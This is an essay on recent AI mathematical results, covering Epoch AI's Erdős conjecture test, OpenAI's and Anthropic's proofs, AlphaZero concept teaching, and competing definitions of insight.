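In their announcements, AI companies say little about how often a search fails. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, and complained that companies also often leave out the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, designed a test to deal with most of these problems.

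Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. An attempt counted only if Lean accepted a proof of the conjecture or its negation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

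Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and the total rose to five.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments, on a first look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | One |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Three |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Three |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | One |
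| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | One |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that reaching these five solutions cost more than $220,000. The 14 successful attempts account for about $4,600 of that, or 2 per cent. Most of the attempts failed, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved.

Repetition clearly matters, because if each attempt at problem 548 has a one-in-three chance of success, ten attempts give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. But all five models had the same checker, tools and budget in the main test, and only Astra solved anything, so the difference came from what the models proposed. Part of that difference may be skill at writing Lean, since a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it gets no credit.

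Astra reached the same conclusion about problem 74 in three different ways. This is some evidence of discovery, because a model that had memorised one solution would tend to repeat it. Bloom stresses that this count is superficial, and that it will take time to judge which proofs really differ.

### What mathematicians have found in the proofs

Problem 1 shows how hard it is to say where an idea came from. Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In the best previous construction, the largest number was about $0.22 \cdot 2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

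Its argument uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices and constructs the sets from them. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. The model produced the construction, but this suggests that a new way of seeing the problem came from Bloom.

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. They describe a spectrum, with solutions copied from the literature at one end and legitimate new uses of known techniques towards the other.

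In October, OpenAI greatly increased the experts' backlog. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The number of groups is about 9 per cent of the number of problems, which isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release.

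Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that about half of the results appeared without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

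A Lean proof does not make an argument intelligible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was struck by a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human yet seemed to have understood it or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found much of the text unclear.

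Experts have explained one result from the release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. If it holds, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ grows roughly as $x^{1/2}$. The new result limits the error to roughly $x^{7/8}$. This bound is much weaker, but nobody had previously proved a bound with an exponent below 1.

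Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would require new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed none, and instead uncovered hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts had the same ideas and had not connected them. A sceptic could call the result a blend, but people also solve the candle problem by connecting familiar things in an unexpected way.

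Another result looks more like persistence than insight. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious barrier in it, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The committee of physicists that checked the result doesn't claim to understand the 1,147-page proof fully.

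### Who had the idea in the Riemann proof

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

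Almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. Alpöge instead used his own expertise to guide Claude through repeated attempts, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. In a letter that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had Claude work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the right situation in which to try the same thing for the real problem. Claude then proposed many steps that astonished him, including one about how long a certain chain of transformations should be.

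If this is accurate, the human chose the analogy and the model found much of what made it work, so neither had the whole insight. The account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, and he admits he hasn't mastered all the mathematics around the proof. Before any proof existed, Tao had said that the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Readers can eventually judge the proof by this standard, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says its length, breadth and rough state make it impossible to tell so far whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

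### Teaching a machine's ideas to experts

Chess offers a more direct test of whether a network has ideas worth having. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond what human players knew. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

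This is stronger evidence than a winning move, which search alone might produce. A concept that improves someone's play on further positions must capture a regularity. It also answers the sceptic's premise about data fairly well, since AlphaZero had no human games to blend. But four people are a small sample, and some of their improvement may come from practice with one type of position. The researchers also did part of the work by finding the concepts and choosing positions that make them clear, much as Bloom did with his lattices.

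### Defining insight without experience

If insight requires the feeling of "aha", whether a statistical model can have one depends on whether it can be conscious, which studies of sudden turns in models' reasoning can't answer. Several definitions of insight don't require the feeling.

One could define insight by its result, as a correct solution that is both new and difficult. This would count Astra's disproofs, but it would count too much else. Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by direct computer search that

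$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

The result was new and overturned a conjecture almost 200 years old. The program that found it simply tried combinations, and few people would say it had an insight.

Another approach is to define insight by how much work it saves. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, but someone who notices that they form 50 pairs totaling 101 each can multiply 50 by 101 to get 5,050. This definition excludes Lander and Parkin's program. However, the length of a solution depends on what one can take for granted. When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, the written proof had 18 pages. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. So the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are not evidence that it lacks a good idea. Alpöge expects others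 to simplify it massively.

The chess study suggests a definition based on teaching: a system has had an insight if others can learn from it to solve problems they couldn't solve before. This is easy to test, but it makes insight depend on the audience. The definition would exclude an idea that nobody has understood yet, and it would include a textbook, which doesn't solve anything.

Restructuring is the definition closest to what psychologists mean by insight. A system restructures a problem when it comes to represent it differently and the new representation leads to the solution. This definition excludes blind search and doesn't require an audience. Critics can object that every layer of a network changes the representation, which would make insight trivial. The definition therefore also needs to require that the system failed with one representation and then succeeded because it changed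 to another. A researcher could test this by restoring the old representation and checking whether the solution disappears.

The restructuring definition also does not specify a timescale. The network that learned modular addition arguably met the definition, but over thousands of passes through the data and not while working on one problem. The mathematical results are closer to the human case, since a model with fixed weights found each solution during one extended attempt. However, the published proofs contain only the justification. Researchers would also need the model's failed attempts and its internal activity to learn whether a change of representation produced the solution.
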